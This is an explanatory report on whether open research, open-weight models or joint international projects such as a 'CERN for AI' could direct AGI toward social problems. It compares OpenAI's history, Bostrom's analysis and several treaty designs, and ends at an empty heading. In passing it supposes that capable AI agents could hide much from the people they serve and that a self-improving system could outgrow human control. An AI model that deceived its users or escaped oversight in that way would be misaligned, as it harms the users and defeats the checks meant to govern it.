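# Open research and international cooperation as ways to direct AGI toward society's problems: feasibility and obstacles

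## The question and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build one, and their leaders often justify the attempt by pointing to what it could do about disease, poverty and climate change. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI would help cure cancer and might help eradicate tropical diseases, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

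The technology does not guarantee that outcome. A system that can read the literature on malaria can also write advertisements or break into computers, and the companies building it need customers. There are two recurring proposals for steering it. One is openness, where researchers publish their methods, code and finished models so that anyone can apply them to any problem. The other is cooperation between states, which might build advanced AI together or agree on limits to it. Both proposals are older than today's AI models, and people who share the aim still disagree about whether either could work.

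### AGI, frontier models, compute and weights

Definitions of AGI vary. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has a stricter definition. In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he asks for "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has", and at Davos he counted working robots as part of it. Benjamin Larsen, who leads a World Economic Forum expert council on AGI, described a looser working definition (human-like performance on cognitive tasks in a range of digital settings) and conceded that some systems already meet it to some extent.

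People who disagree about when AGI will arrive may actually disagree about what it is. Forecasts also change quickly. At Davos, Amodei guessed that AI might be better than humans at everything within one or two years, perhaps a little longer, while Hassabis spoke of five to ten. Fortune (2026) reported that same week that Hassabis thought current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun did not think large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, would lead to it. By October, Hassabis had shortened his estimate to two or three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

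A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The cutoff is a matter of convention, and Hassabis proposes that a standards body set it using benchmark scores and revise it as models improve.

Such a model starts as a network of random numbers. Developers run huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjust the numbers until its predictions improve. The finished numbers are the model's weights. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, explained that people often describe these numerical parameters as the model's brains. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips.

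Model weights are very expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy, so a public release is close to irreversible. Compute is physical hardware. It has an owner, suppliers can refuse to sell it, and the buildings that house it use a lot of electricity. Proposals for openness therefore tend to focus on weights, and proposals for limits on compute.

In the United States the main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI; in China, DeepSeek is the best known of several. Private money pays for most of their work, either from a rich parent company or from investors who expect revenue later. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, recounted that Google's laboratory worked for years without pressure to contribute to profits and is now central to Google's main products. Anthropic has no parent company. At Davos, Amodei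 said of its finances that more compute gives a more capable model, which brings in more revenue. By his figures, revenue went from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $10 billion in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), acknowledged in *Our principles* that the company was "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small".

This way of paying already steers the work to some extent. Hassabis told Albergotti that developers now have to "balance serving with training." A chip being used to answer customers' questions is not available for an experiment.

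### What "directing development" can mean

People who want to direct AGI toward society's problems may want any of three things, and a policy can achieve one without advancing the other two.

People who ask this question may want a say in which capabilities developers build. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, exists because DeepMind chose to work on biology. Hassabis said at Davos that the industry does too little work of this kind.

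They may care instead about what people do with finished systems. A general model can serve a hospital or a casino, and its developer doesn't have to choose between them during training. Altman's principles of April 2026 leave this choice largely to users. He expects that if everyone has capable AI and plenty of compute, people will find valuable uses for them, including new science. He may be right, but this prediction doesn't provide a way to steer what users do.

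Or they may care about who receives the gains, whether as income, cheap access or medicines. A company could keep all its methods secret and still share its profits widely. A group of states could split the proceeds of a shared system fairly without using it to study a tropical disease.

### Degrees of openness

"Open" is just as ambiguous. A published paper describes a method, which a reader with enough compute can try to reproduce. Published code saves that reader from writing the program and lets others find mistakes in it. Published training data lets outsiders check what a model learned from, and published weights let them use the model without paying to train it. Open decision-making about goals gives outsiders a voice in what a developer builds next, which publishing these materials does not.

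A developer can offer any of these without the rest. OpenAI published a paper when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models, announced in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell them. Goldman reported that the company still kept its most valuable intellectual property secret. Such a release is accurately called "open-weight", which means that anyone may download the weights, whether or not the data and code are public.

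Open decision-making is the rarest kind of openness. Altman wrote that democratic processes, and not only AI laboratories, should decide the key questions about AI, but he described no procedure for doing this.

### OpenAI's promise and its retreat

OpenAI is the natural test case because its founders promised openness in its name. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk to ask about a "Manhattan Project for AI". He suggested that a non-profit hold the technology so that it belonged to the world, and that staff earn start-up-like pay if the project worked. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation". Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from court records.

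That December OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit that would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions. Its funders had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. OpenAI qualified this commitment to openness from the start. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published a day later, quotes OpenAI's website on distributing AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The announcement now on OpenAI's site lacks the word "safely".

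In private the commitment was narrower. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He explained that the "Open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once somebody had built it, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the email after Musk had sued the company, so one party to the dispute selected this evidence, though the wording is hard to read any other way.

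American non-profits describe their mission in an annual tax return, and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's versions. In 2016 OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", but it deleted that sentence in 2018.

The charter dates from the same year; Clark (2018), testifying to Congress for OpenAI on 18 April, called it recently published. In it OpenAI said that it published most of its research but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, and that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. OpenAI also made the unusual promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it, typically once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.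 The details were left to case-by-case agreements. Amodei's forecast at Davos, if OpenAI believed it, would put his company close to meeting that condition. Yet in July 2026 Hassabis still described "an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race".

OpenAI had expected in its charter that safety concerns would end its era of free publication, but money and competition did so first. In March 2019 it set up a profit-making arm with a cap on profits. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* cited both competition and safety as grounds for withholding details. When Kahn (2023) asked about the secrecy, Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the main reason was that "it is simply a competitive environment" and that safety would become important as models grew more capable.

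Competition later pushed OpenAI toward openness too. Early in 2025, Altman wrote in a Reddit comment, which Willison preserved, that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights. That August, OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019* connects the change partly to DeepSeek and other Chinese companies, whose open models matched or beat OpenAI's own. Because rivals influenced both OpenAI's closing and its reopening, its history is not a good guide to what openness does under calmer conditions.

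OpenAI denies that it has abandoned anything. Fortune (2026) quoted its explanation that the words and the approach changed "to serve the same goal". This is defensible if "open" means what Sutskever meant by it in 2016, since Altman's 2026 principles centre on wide access to AI. But the principles contain no commitment to publish research, which was the core of the 2015 announcement.

The retreat from openness went beyond one company. Hassabis told Albergotti in January 2026 that laboratories now share some work less openly because of commercial pressure, which he called a shame but understandable. He and people at other leading laboratories disagreed about whether this slowed the field, and neither side offered a measurement. Hassabis thought it did, while the others usually told Albergotti that secrecy made little difference, because staff change employers so often that the ideas spread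 anyway.

### A "CERN for AI"

The idea of a joint international project comes from a different worry. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a laboratory near Geneva where states jointly fund particle physics. According to GCSP, a security-policy institute in Geneva, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly floated a "CERN for AI" at the city's AI for Good summit in 2017. He wanted a new institution because he thought the existing ones would fail, not because he feared that AGI was about to arrive. TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017) reported that he told the summit the field was "not nearly as close" to strong AI as many believed.

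Marcus set out the argument in a New York Times op-ed that Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted. He argued that university laboratories were too small, because a machine that truly reads needs advances in parsing sentences, representing knowledge and inferring what a writer left unsaid, each a lifetime's work for one group. Corporate laboratories had the resources, he said, but concentrated on narrow problems such as placing advertisements and screening out offensive videos. OpenAI had about 50 staff, while CERN had thousands of scientists and billions of dollars, took on ambitious, tightly defined projects, and shared its results with the world. He proposed an international mission to teach machines to read, with AI as a public good rather than "the property of a privileged few".

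Marcus thought corporate research unlikely to lead to major breakthroughs, which now looks mistaken. He wrote that nobody had yet designed a machine that could read reliably at the level of a sixth grader. Less than six years later, a company released GPT-4, which did very well on a simulated bar exam, by Kahn's account, though it still sometimes invented facts. Marcus's concern about ownership looks better founded, because private companies own the best of the machines that can now read.

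The phrase now covers several plans. GCSP lists pooled resources for training frontier models, applications for socially desirable purposes, and fundamental or safety research. Each could be a single site, a network or a common fund.

Hassabis gave the most prominent recent statement of the idea at Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models if all the other big companies were willing, and he answered, "I think so." *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) takes his remarks from Robert Wright's newsletter. He said he had always dreamed that, as AGI came near, the best minds would take the final steps together in an international equivalent of CERN, with philosophers, social scientists and economists helping to work out what people want from the technology. But he added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the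 whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

Wright remarked that this is easy to say when nobody expects the others to agree. Other remarks at Davos support him. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor of The Economist, told Hassabis and Amodei on stage that a CERN-like body was "a million years from where we are", and Amodei said that an enforceable agreement between rival powers to slow down together would be very hard to get.

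Hassabis has since asked for less. In his July essay he proposed that the United States set up a standards body to test frontier models before release, and possibly coordinate a slowdown if things became serious enough. In October, after he had become DeepMind's chair, he said that some international standards body would eventually be needed, as The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* (2026) reported. Such a body could block a dangerous model but couldn't make anyone build a useful one.

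### Four positions

Advocates of open research want developers to publish methods, code and weights, so that people everywhere can apply AI to the problems they know and no small group controls it. Advocates of a joint project want several states to build advanced AI in a shared institution, choose its goals together and divide the benefits. Those who put limits first want states to restrict the most capable systems until people know how to control them, and to decide afterwards how to use them and divide the gains. Those who favour a national or allied lead expect rivals to refuse or break such agreements, so they want one country or alliance to stay ahead and set the terms.

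Much of the disagreement is about facts. The case for a national lead assumes that whoever shares or slows down loses to whoever does not. A joint project or an agreement on limits can survive only if that assumption is false or if the parties can check what each other is doing. Both sides also appeal to history, but it is unclear how far the record of CERN or arms treaties applies to a technology that private companies build and sell. The argument over open weights depends on the good and harm people have done with them so far. Governments may also reject these proposals whatever their merits, so what they have already accepted counts as evidence. Finally, openness and cooperation may change who owns AI and how fast it arrives without much changing what people use it for, which would disappoint everyone who hopes to see AGI work on problems like malaria.

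## The case for open research and open models

Advocates of openness expect it to direct AI in three ways. People outside the leading companies can work on problems that offer little commercial return. They can also find faults that a developer missed. Once many people have their own copies of a model, no single owner decides what it is used for. A large part of the appeal is that none of this needs a treaty or a new institution.

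### Problems without a market

Most universities and charities cannot afford to train a large language model from scratch. Adapting a finished one is much cheaper, because the model has already learned the general patterns of language and needs only some further training on new material. When a company releases the weights of a model it has trained, other groups can adapt it to their own problems and pay only for the further training, even if the company knows nothing about those problems.

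Languages are a good example. Africa has more than 2,000 of them, and Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sunflower* that developers serve the ones with the most speakers first. Their organisation, Sunbird AI in Uganda, adapted Qwen 3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to Ugandan languages. They report that the two resulting models, which anyone may use, understand most of those languages better than any earlier system. Alibaba probably wouldn't have done this work itself, because the speakers of a small Ugandan language are a small market.

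Sunbird still depends on Alibaba, which can decide not to release the next version openly. The Ugandan team also had no say in which capabilities Alibaba built into the system, and changed only what people can do with the finished version.

### Faults that outsiders can find

Someone who rents access to a closed model can only send it questions and study the answers. If the training data are published, a reader can look directly for gaps in what the model learned before those gaps cause a bad answer.

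*Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of check in medicine. The team, at the Swiss university EPFL, combined eight public collections of medical questions and answers and had a language model label each item by setting, severity and speciality. Emergency care made up only 15% of the items and life-threatening cases less than 9%, although good advice matters most there. After four physicians had checked the instructions and a sample of the output, the team used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model to write new cases. Emergency care made up 38.7% of one batch. The physicians also cut phrasing that assumed an American hospital and made sure that the filter for outdated advice did not remove treatments still standard in poorer countries.

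Training on the new collection raised one model's average score on medical benchmarks from 47.2% to 53.8%. In a separate comparison, an AI judge rated the team's version of Google's Gemma model above MedGemma, Google's medical version, 58.6% of the time. The team calibrated the judge against 204 human raters, but both evaluations used test questions rather than patients.

The fault was in public data that the team had gathered itself, so this is not an example of outsiders catching a company's mistake. It does show that outsiders would need access to the training data to catch one. Google has not disclosed MedGemma's training data, so nobody outside the company can run the same check, even though the weights are public. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues acknowledge, however, that fully open models generally lag behind others, partly because their makers cannot train on private clinical records.

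### Uses that no owner has to approve

A company that runs a model as a service can change the price, forbid some uses or withdraw the model. Its customers also have to send it their data. An organisation that runs its own copy on its own computers avoids all of this.

The Swiss canton of Ticino translates sensitive government documents with an in-house service built on Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model, so the documents do not go to a commercial provider. CSCS (2026), the Swiss national supercomputing centre, which helped make Apertus, reports this use and another at Bajour, a news outlet in Basel. Bajour runs Apertus in its newsroom and has built a tool that searches years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians whose later actions contradict their statements. A company with government customers might have hesitated to build such a tool.

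Both uses are modest, and the account of them comes from the model's own developers. A fraudster with a copy of the weights can also use the model without permission, just as a canton can. Spreading control among many people protects against one owner's bad choices, but it doesn't by itself lead anyone to work on malaria.

### Who makes the case

The holders of this position agree on the benefits of openness and differ on who should pay for it and how much to open.

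LAION, a German non-profit that publishes AI datasets and models, made one of the most ambitious proposals in March 2023. *PETITION FOR KEEPING UP THE PROGRESS TEMPO ON AI RESEARCH* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) asked the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and other willing countries to fund a shared supercomputing facility with at least 100,000 AI chips. Democratically elected institutions would oversee it. Researchers there would train models on the scale of GPT-4 and publish them with access to the training data. Risky experiments would take place in laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology, and the laboratories would publish their safety results. heise online's *Top researchers on the AI Act* describes how such a facility could work. Research groups would apply for computing time as they do at an ordinary computing centre, and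 large joint projects would get priority. The precedent was BigScience, a collaboration of many groups that trained the BLOOM model on one French machine.

LAION's organisers wanted 10,000 signatures, according to The Decoder. They got 3,627, and openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) lists the petition as failed.

Apertus is a small, national version of the same idea. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report training it on up to 4,096 chips, about 4% of what LAION asked for. The training text covers 1,811 languages, is about 40% non-English, and excludes websites whose owners opted out of AI collection. The team published the code, the scripts that reconstruct the data, and copies of the model from different stages of training. In July 2026 it released version 1.5, which also handles images and audio. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told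 CSCS that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". That is realistic, but it means Apertus offers an alternative to frontier models and does little to steer their development.

Meta has far more computing power but has been less consistent about openness. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open source "is necessary for a positive AI future" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Early in 2026 Meta declined to release the weights of its model Muse Spark, citing safety (eWeek, *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*). In August it changed course again. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta was opening the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and promising those of a version of Muse Spark 1.2.

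Zuckerberg gave his reasons in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026). He thinks no superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people want different things, and that safety has to come from a balance of power. He expects that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases that lacked merit, but that if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now.

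Zuckerberg argues for wide access, and only partly for openness. People would get that access largely through personal AI agents that Meta would offer free or for a fee. On model weights, he promises in the essay only to "resume releasing some open source models soon". He also supports controls on chip exports and wants America and its allies to stay ahead, positions that LAION would not combine with wide access.

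China's government supports open source as well. It initiated the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 states have joined and whose functions include supporting an open-source ecosystem, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Chinese companies have an interest in this because they make many of the open-weight models that developers elsewhere, including Sunbird, build on.

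Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, wants to go beyond open weights. A model with open weights usually still has one maker, who decided what to train and when to publish. Goertzel founded SingularityNET in 2017 as a decentralised marketplace where independent AI programs can trade services, and he hopes that AGI will grow out of a network like this, with no single owner at any stage. Hardware makes this difficult, because a network's programs and rules can be open to everyone, but whoever owns the most chips can still run the most AI on it or build a rival outside it.

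### Bostrom's analysis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) is a careful early analysis of the subject. It distinguishes between kinds of openness and separates their short-term effects from their long-term ones.

He thought nearly any increase in openness would be desirable in the short run, because more people could use existing techniques at little cost. He expected the effect to be small, since so much was already public. Laboratories have become more secretive since then, so opening up might have a larger effect today.

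Over a longer period, openness may reduce investment in new ideas, because a company earns less from an idea it cannot keep to itself. Some incentives remain, since the inventor has a head start, can sell related products, and can recruit researchers who want to publish. Bostrom concluded that a rule requiring everyone to be open could speed or slow progress, but that one laboratory choosing to open its basic research would probably speed it.

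His main concern was the arrival of superintelligence. He asked how openness would affect the control problem (getting AI systems to do what their designers intend) and the political problem (getting whoever commands those systems to serve the common good).

He reasoned that if every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in chips and data, so more of them will be close to the front in the final stages of development. If the leader then needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling its system, it can take that time if its rivals are far behind, but it would lose its lead if several are close. The more close rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. A lead also matters if safety reduces performance, because only a developer far ahead of its rivals could use a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe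 one.

On the political problem, openness makes it less likely that a small group keeps the benefits for itself, which Bostrom found attractive. But it also leaves more independent actors who would have to coordinate, and he worried about technologies that make attack much easier than defence, such as cheap engineered microbes. Openness could also help a small group to win. Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model in which an AI needs *k* key ideas and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. In *y* years a lone researcher finds one particular idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*) and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. For a secretive team of *n* people the chance per idea is *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), so the team is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed. With *r* = 0.1, one year and a team of ten (illustrative numbers, not Bostrom's), the team is about 6.6 times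 as likely to succeed if one idea is enough and about 290 times as likely if it takes three. Secrecy therefore favours big teams. If everyone publishes, whoever finds the last idea may win, and a small group's chances are then roughly proportional to its size.

Publishing algorithms can spread power widely if ideas are the bottleneck, but if chips are, it shifts power toward whoever owns the chips. Amodei's remark at Davos that more compute gives a more capable model suggests that chips matter a great deal at present, which weakens this case for openness.

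Bostrom's verdict depended on what a developer shares:

- **Science and source code.** Useful early, dangerous near the end because of the race. A project could start open and close later, but then nobody should treat its openness as a binding promise to share the results.
- **Safety techniques.** He called sharing these "unambiguously good", provided that it does not reveal too much else.
- **Capabilities and forecasts.** Mixed. The public and governments get time to prepare, but rivals learn how close the race is. (In one simple model that he cites, this knowledge alone raises the risk.)
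- **Goals and governance.** Generally welcome, because rivals who expect to share in the gains have less reason to cut corners.

OpenAI went from open to closed, the path he described for science and code, and its early openness did turn out not to be binding.

Bostrom's verdict also depended on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so anyone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want the faster cures that openness may bring. His case against openness is strongest for those who give equal weight to future generations. Even people who worked on AI safety disagreed about openness. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted the disagreement and thought the fear of concentrated power was justified.

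### The defenders' replies

Defenders of openness reply that secrecy doesn't prevent a race. Schuhmann and colleagues argued that if public research slowed down, companies and states would continue "in the dark", where nobody else could check their work. Zuckerberg adds that competitors already copy innovations within months, and if that is right, publishing more would intensify the race only a little. But in the same essay he calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" and warns that delaying American releases by a month could put the country's leadership at risk. Openness may not cause this pressure, but a developer who believes such short leads matter cannot take Bostrom's six months.

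Zuckerberg's second answer is that many AI systems, working for different people, would keep each other in check. Bostrom had considered this idea and wrote that several AIs might compete with each other and still not serve humans, just as competition among modern humans did nothing for the other human species that once shared the planet. And if developers all start from the same published code, their systems may share the same flaw. The Ugandan language models and the Meditron medical models show how this could happen, since both teams started from existing models. Zuckerberg would like several frontier laboratories with different values, which would help with the shared flaw, but this depends on who can afford to train a frontier model.

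He also concedes that a system able to improve itself could become more powerful than everyone else combined using a fraction of the world's compute. His remedy, which does not depend on open weights, is for companies to build enough data centres and commit most of their capacity to people's own goals.

The most practical reply concerns misuse. Zuckerberg expects defenders to gain more than attackers if everyone has the same tools, because they can find and repair weaknesses across millions of systems. He says that Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open AI, relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities after a recent security incident. For biological weapons, he would restrict physical materials, speed up the approval of new treatments, and change strategy if harmful examples appear. That last step works for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but not for weights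 that people have already downloaded. Fortune (2026) reported that critics derided the essay as fantastical, though its claim about cybersecurity, at least, could be tested against evidence.

### What observation could settle

Researchers can already test much of this case. They can count how many groups adapt open models to neglected problems and check whether anyone uses the results. They can also compare how quickly people find and repair faults in open and closed systems, and assess whether attackers or defenders gain more from a release. A later part of this report covers what open models have done in practice so far.

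Bostrom's argument about the race is partly testable. Anyone can measure how far the second-best developer trails the best, and watch whether developers still delay releases for safety when a rival is close behind. We can only guess how they would behave in the last months before superintelligence, although their behavior under milder pressure is some evidence.

Nobody can yet test whether many superintelligent agents would hold each other in check, but Zuckerberg proposes wide adoption as a sign of success. He argues that people will not adopt agents they distrust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, developers must have solved alignment with individuals' interests. But adoption would only be evidence that people trust the agents, not that they should. People adopt plenty of products that work against their interests, often because the harm is slow or hard to see, and an agent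 skilled enough to run someone's finances could presumably hide a lot from them.

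## The case for a joint international project

Advocates of a joint international project think there are already too many developers at the frontier, whereas Zuckerberg expects safety to come from many AI systems that check each other. The advocates want several states to pay for one developer together, choose its goals and share what it produces. With no close rival, that developer could take months longer than the race Bostrom describes would allow. Countries that now buy their AI from American or Chinese companies would also have a say in what the developer builds.

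### What pooling would change

Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, compares AI development in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* to a world where one person has to put up each building, because the builders distrust each other or the law stops them from teaming up. He points out that the field's best security engineer and best safety researcher each currently work on only one company's models, and perhaps not the most capable ones. In a merged project, both would work on the system where mistakes matter most.

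Like Bostrom, he values a long lead, because a project far ahead of its rivals could stop after a bad test and find out what went wrong. His last argument is about fairness. Because everyone is exposed to the risks of superhuman AI, he thinks that everyone should share in the benefits and that neither a company answering to shareholders nor a single government should decide how to build it.

Pooling talent could help even a modest laboratory, but the project would have the extra time only if it led by a wide margin. That requires the strongest American companies, and probably the strongest Chinese ones, to be either inside the project or far behind it. Two of the most developed plans don't meet this condition.

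In Brundage's plan, the members would first build secure chips and data centres, next work together on safety and agree on how to scale up, and only then pool their efforts to take AI well beyond human ability. Work on problems like disease would come mostly at the end, when the members would apply the system to them directly and give people around the world remote access to use it on problems of their own. He notes that climate change isn't a purely technical problem, although cheap carbon capture would simplify its politics.

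### Three meanings of "CERN for AI"

Of the three kinds of plan that GCSP lists under this name, only one could produce AGI.

One proposal is a laboratory for safety research. The London foreign-policy institute Chatham House describes a body with its own computers and privileged access to companies' models and training data. Its researchers would compare the safety of different developers' systems and publish tests and datasets that companies have little reason to pay for. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, had proposed a similar body, the AI Safety Project, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). They saw two difficulties. A researcher with deep access to a model might copy it or work out how to rebuild it, so companies would hesitate to grant that access. A new laboratory might also draw safety researchers away from the companies,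 where they can watch the most capable systems being made. Such a laboratory could find a dangerous fault but would have little influence over what companies build.

A second kind of institution would supply AI to people whom the market serves badly, which is close to what Marcus wanted in 2017. Ho and colleagues proposed one called the Frontier AI Collaborative, modelled partly on Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccine development and negotiates bulk purchases for poorer countries. The Collaborative would buy or develop suitable systems, keep prices low and help with training and infrastructure. Its focus on neglected needs is more direct than that of anything else in this field, but Ho and colleagues doubted that it would do more good than other forms of development aid, because many of its intended users have many other unmet needs besides access to AI.

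The European Union is funding a narrower project of this kind. According to *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (Pala, 2026), the European Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages. The competition was for a model with more than 400 billion parameters.

The third meaning is a project to build AGI, or at least frontier models. It could change the race, which the other two would mostly not affect, but it costs far more and requires states to give up far more control. A government can endorse a "CERN for AI" without saying which of the three it means. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has called for a CERN for AI, and the most detailed European plan combines elements of all three.

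### The main designs

The philosopher William MacAskill drafted a plan for a project led by the United States in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international body that set up the first global satellite communications network. As Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains, other countries would influence a small number of decisions while the US ran the project from day to day. MacAskill describes the note as work in progress and does not plan to take it much further.

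The Oxford paper *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the US and addresses "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI resources that are too small to stay at the frontier alone. Abecassis and colleagues argue that these countries will fall behind if they avoid foreign AI systems, but that relying on them lets the supplier cut off access or exploit their data.

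*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) is the European plan, written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations. It proposes an institution for "trustworthy general-purpose AI" that would also work on applications for problems such as climate change.

| | Intelsat for AGI | Oxford blueprint | European plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as founders; others can buy in | Bridge powers, with no list of names | EU and associated European states, plus the UK, Switzerland and Canada |
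| **Votes** | In proportion to equity; US 52% | Left open | Partly by investment; major decisions need a weighted supermajority |
| **Weights** | Project owns them; founders hold encrypted parts | Founders choose between licensing, central control and open release | Open, licensed or kept in-house, depending on the danger |
| **Outsiders** | Access and a share of equity if they stop frontier training; otherwise no AI trade | Possible research partnerships | Partial membership and access to less sensitive work |
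| **Benefits** | Profits by investment, plus 10% of equity for countries in good standing | Cheap access and licences for members | Dividends, data and research for participants |

Each CERN member state has one vote, whatever it pays, according to Chatham House. Despite its name, the European plan by Petropoulos and colleagues would instead give bigger investors more weight, which makes sense if a few countries have to find most of the money. Its board of national representatives would decide only on strategy, and the European Commission might get a tie-breaking seat.

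The European plan would restrict access to model weights as models improve. The institution would publish its early models. Approved companies could license the weights of models too dangerous to publish, in return for funding. For the most dangerous models, the institution would keep the weights and answer users' requests itself. This resembles the path from openness to secrecy that Bostrom described for science and code, except that a public body rather than a company would decide when to stop publishing.

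MacAskill pays most attention to outsiders because his plan depends on them. A country is "in good standing" if it can show that it hasn't trained a model using more than 10²⁷ FLOP without permission and hasn't attacked a member. Countries in good standing get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill encourages China to join as a non-founder, unlike people who favour an allied partnership that excludes it. To make this easier, he keeps Taiwan out of the founding group, although the project would rely on chips from Taiwan's TSMC.

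The other two plans focus mainly on what members would gain. Abecassis and colleagues list sovereignty, competitiveness, bargaining power and stronger militaries. They also argue that members with different interests would find it harder to withhold technology from everyone else, but that is a much weaker assurance than a share of the profits. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki propose that the European plan pay dividends from commercial models to shareholders.

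Petropoulos and colleagues would steer the research by requiring programmes to tackle problems that universities and companies were unlikely to take on by themselves, such as developing materials for capturing carbon and discovering new drugs. MacAskill would have his project favour helpful capabilities over dangerous ones. The companion papers at Forethought give forecasting and ethical deliberation as examples of helpful capabilities, and the ability to automate AI research as the most dangerous. Neither disease nor poverty is among the examples, presumably because MacAskill is more worried about surviving the arrival of superintelligence than about what people do with it afterwards.

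### A voting rule in numbers

Under MacAskill's proposal, the US would hold 52% of the project's equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Countries in good standing would share 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals, but companies and individuals would get no votes.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US can make them alone. For major decisions, such as setting constraints on the AI's values, deploying a model or releasing weights, MacAskill wants two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

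If countries buy all 23 points, so that every point carries a vote, the smaller countries have real influence. The US then needs 66.7 points and is 14.7 short. The eight other founders can bring the total to 67, but only if they all agree. If one with an average holding of 1.9 points refuses, the total drops to 65.1 and the US has to seek support from the rest of the world.

They have much less if companies buy the 23 points. Those points carry no votes, and if the project leaves them out of the count, only 77 remain. The US then has 52 of the 77, or 67.5%, and passes the two-thirds test without any allies. (It reaches the threshold once companies and individuals hold 22 points, because 52 is exactly two-thirds of 78.) The founders' test is then the only remaining check on the US, since any four of the eight other founders could block the decision by refusing.

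But MacAskill's draft treaty omits the founders' test. It requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions, which include amending the treaty. If American technology companies bought nearly all the equity for sale, the US might be able to rewrite the treaty by itself. This is probably an oversight, and MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong. But other governments would have to insist on correcting it, because the bargain depends on the few decisions that the US cannot make alone.

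The shares reserved for countries in good standing are small. Half of the 10 points are divided equally among countries and half by population. If every country qualified, India, with nearly 18% of the world's people, would hold about 0.9 points. A board seat requires more than 1% of the investment, so India would have to invest to get one.

### The scale of the money

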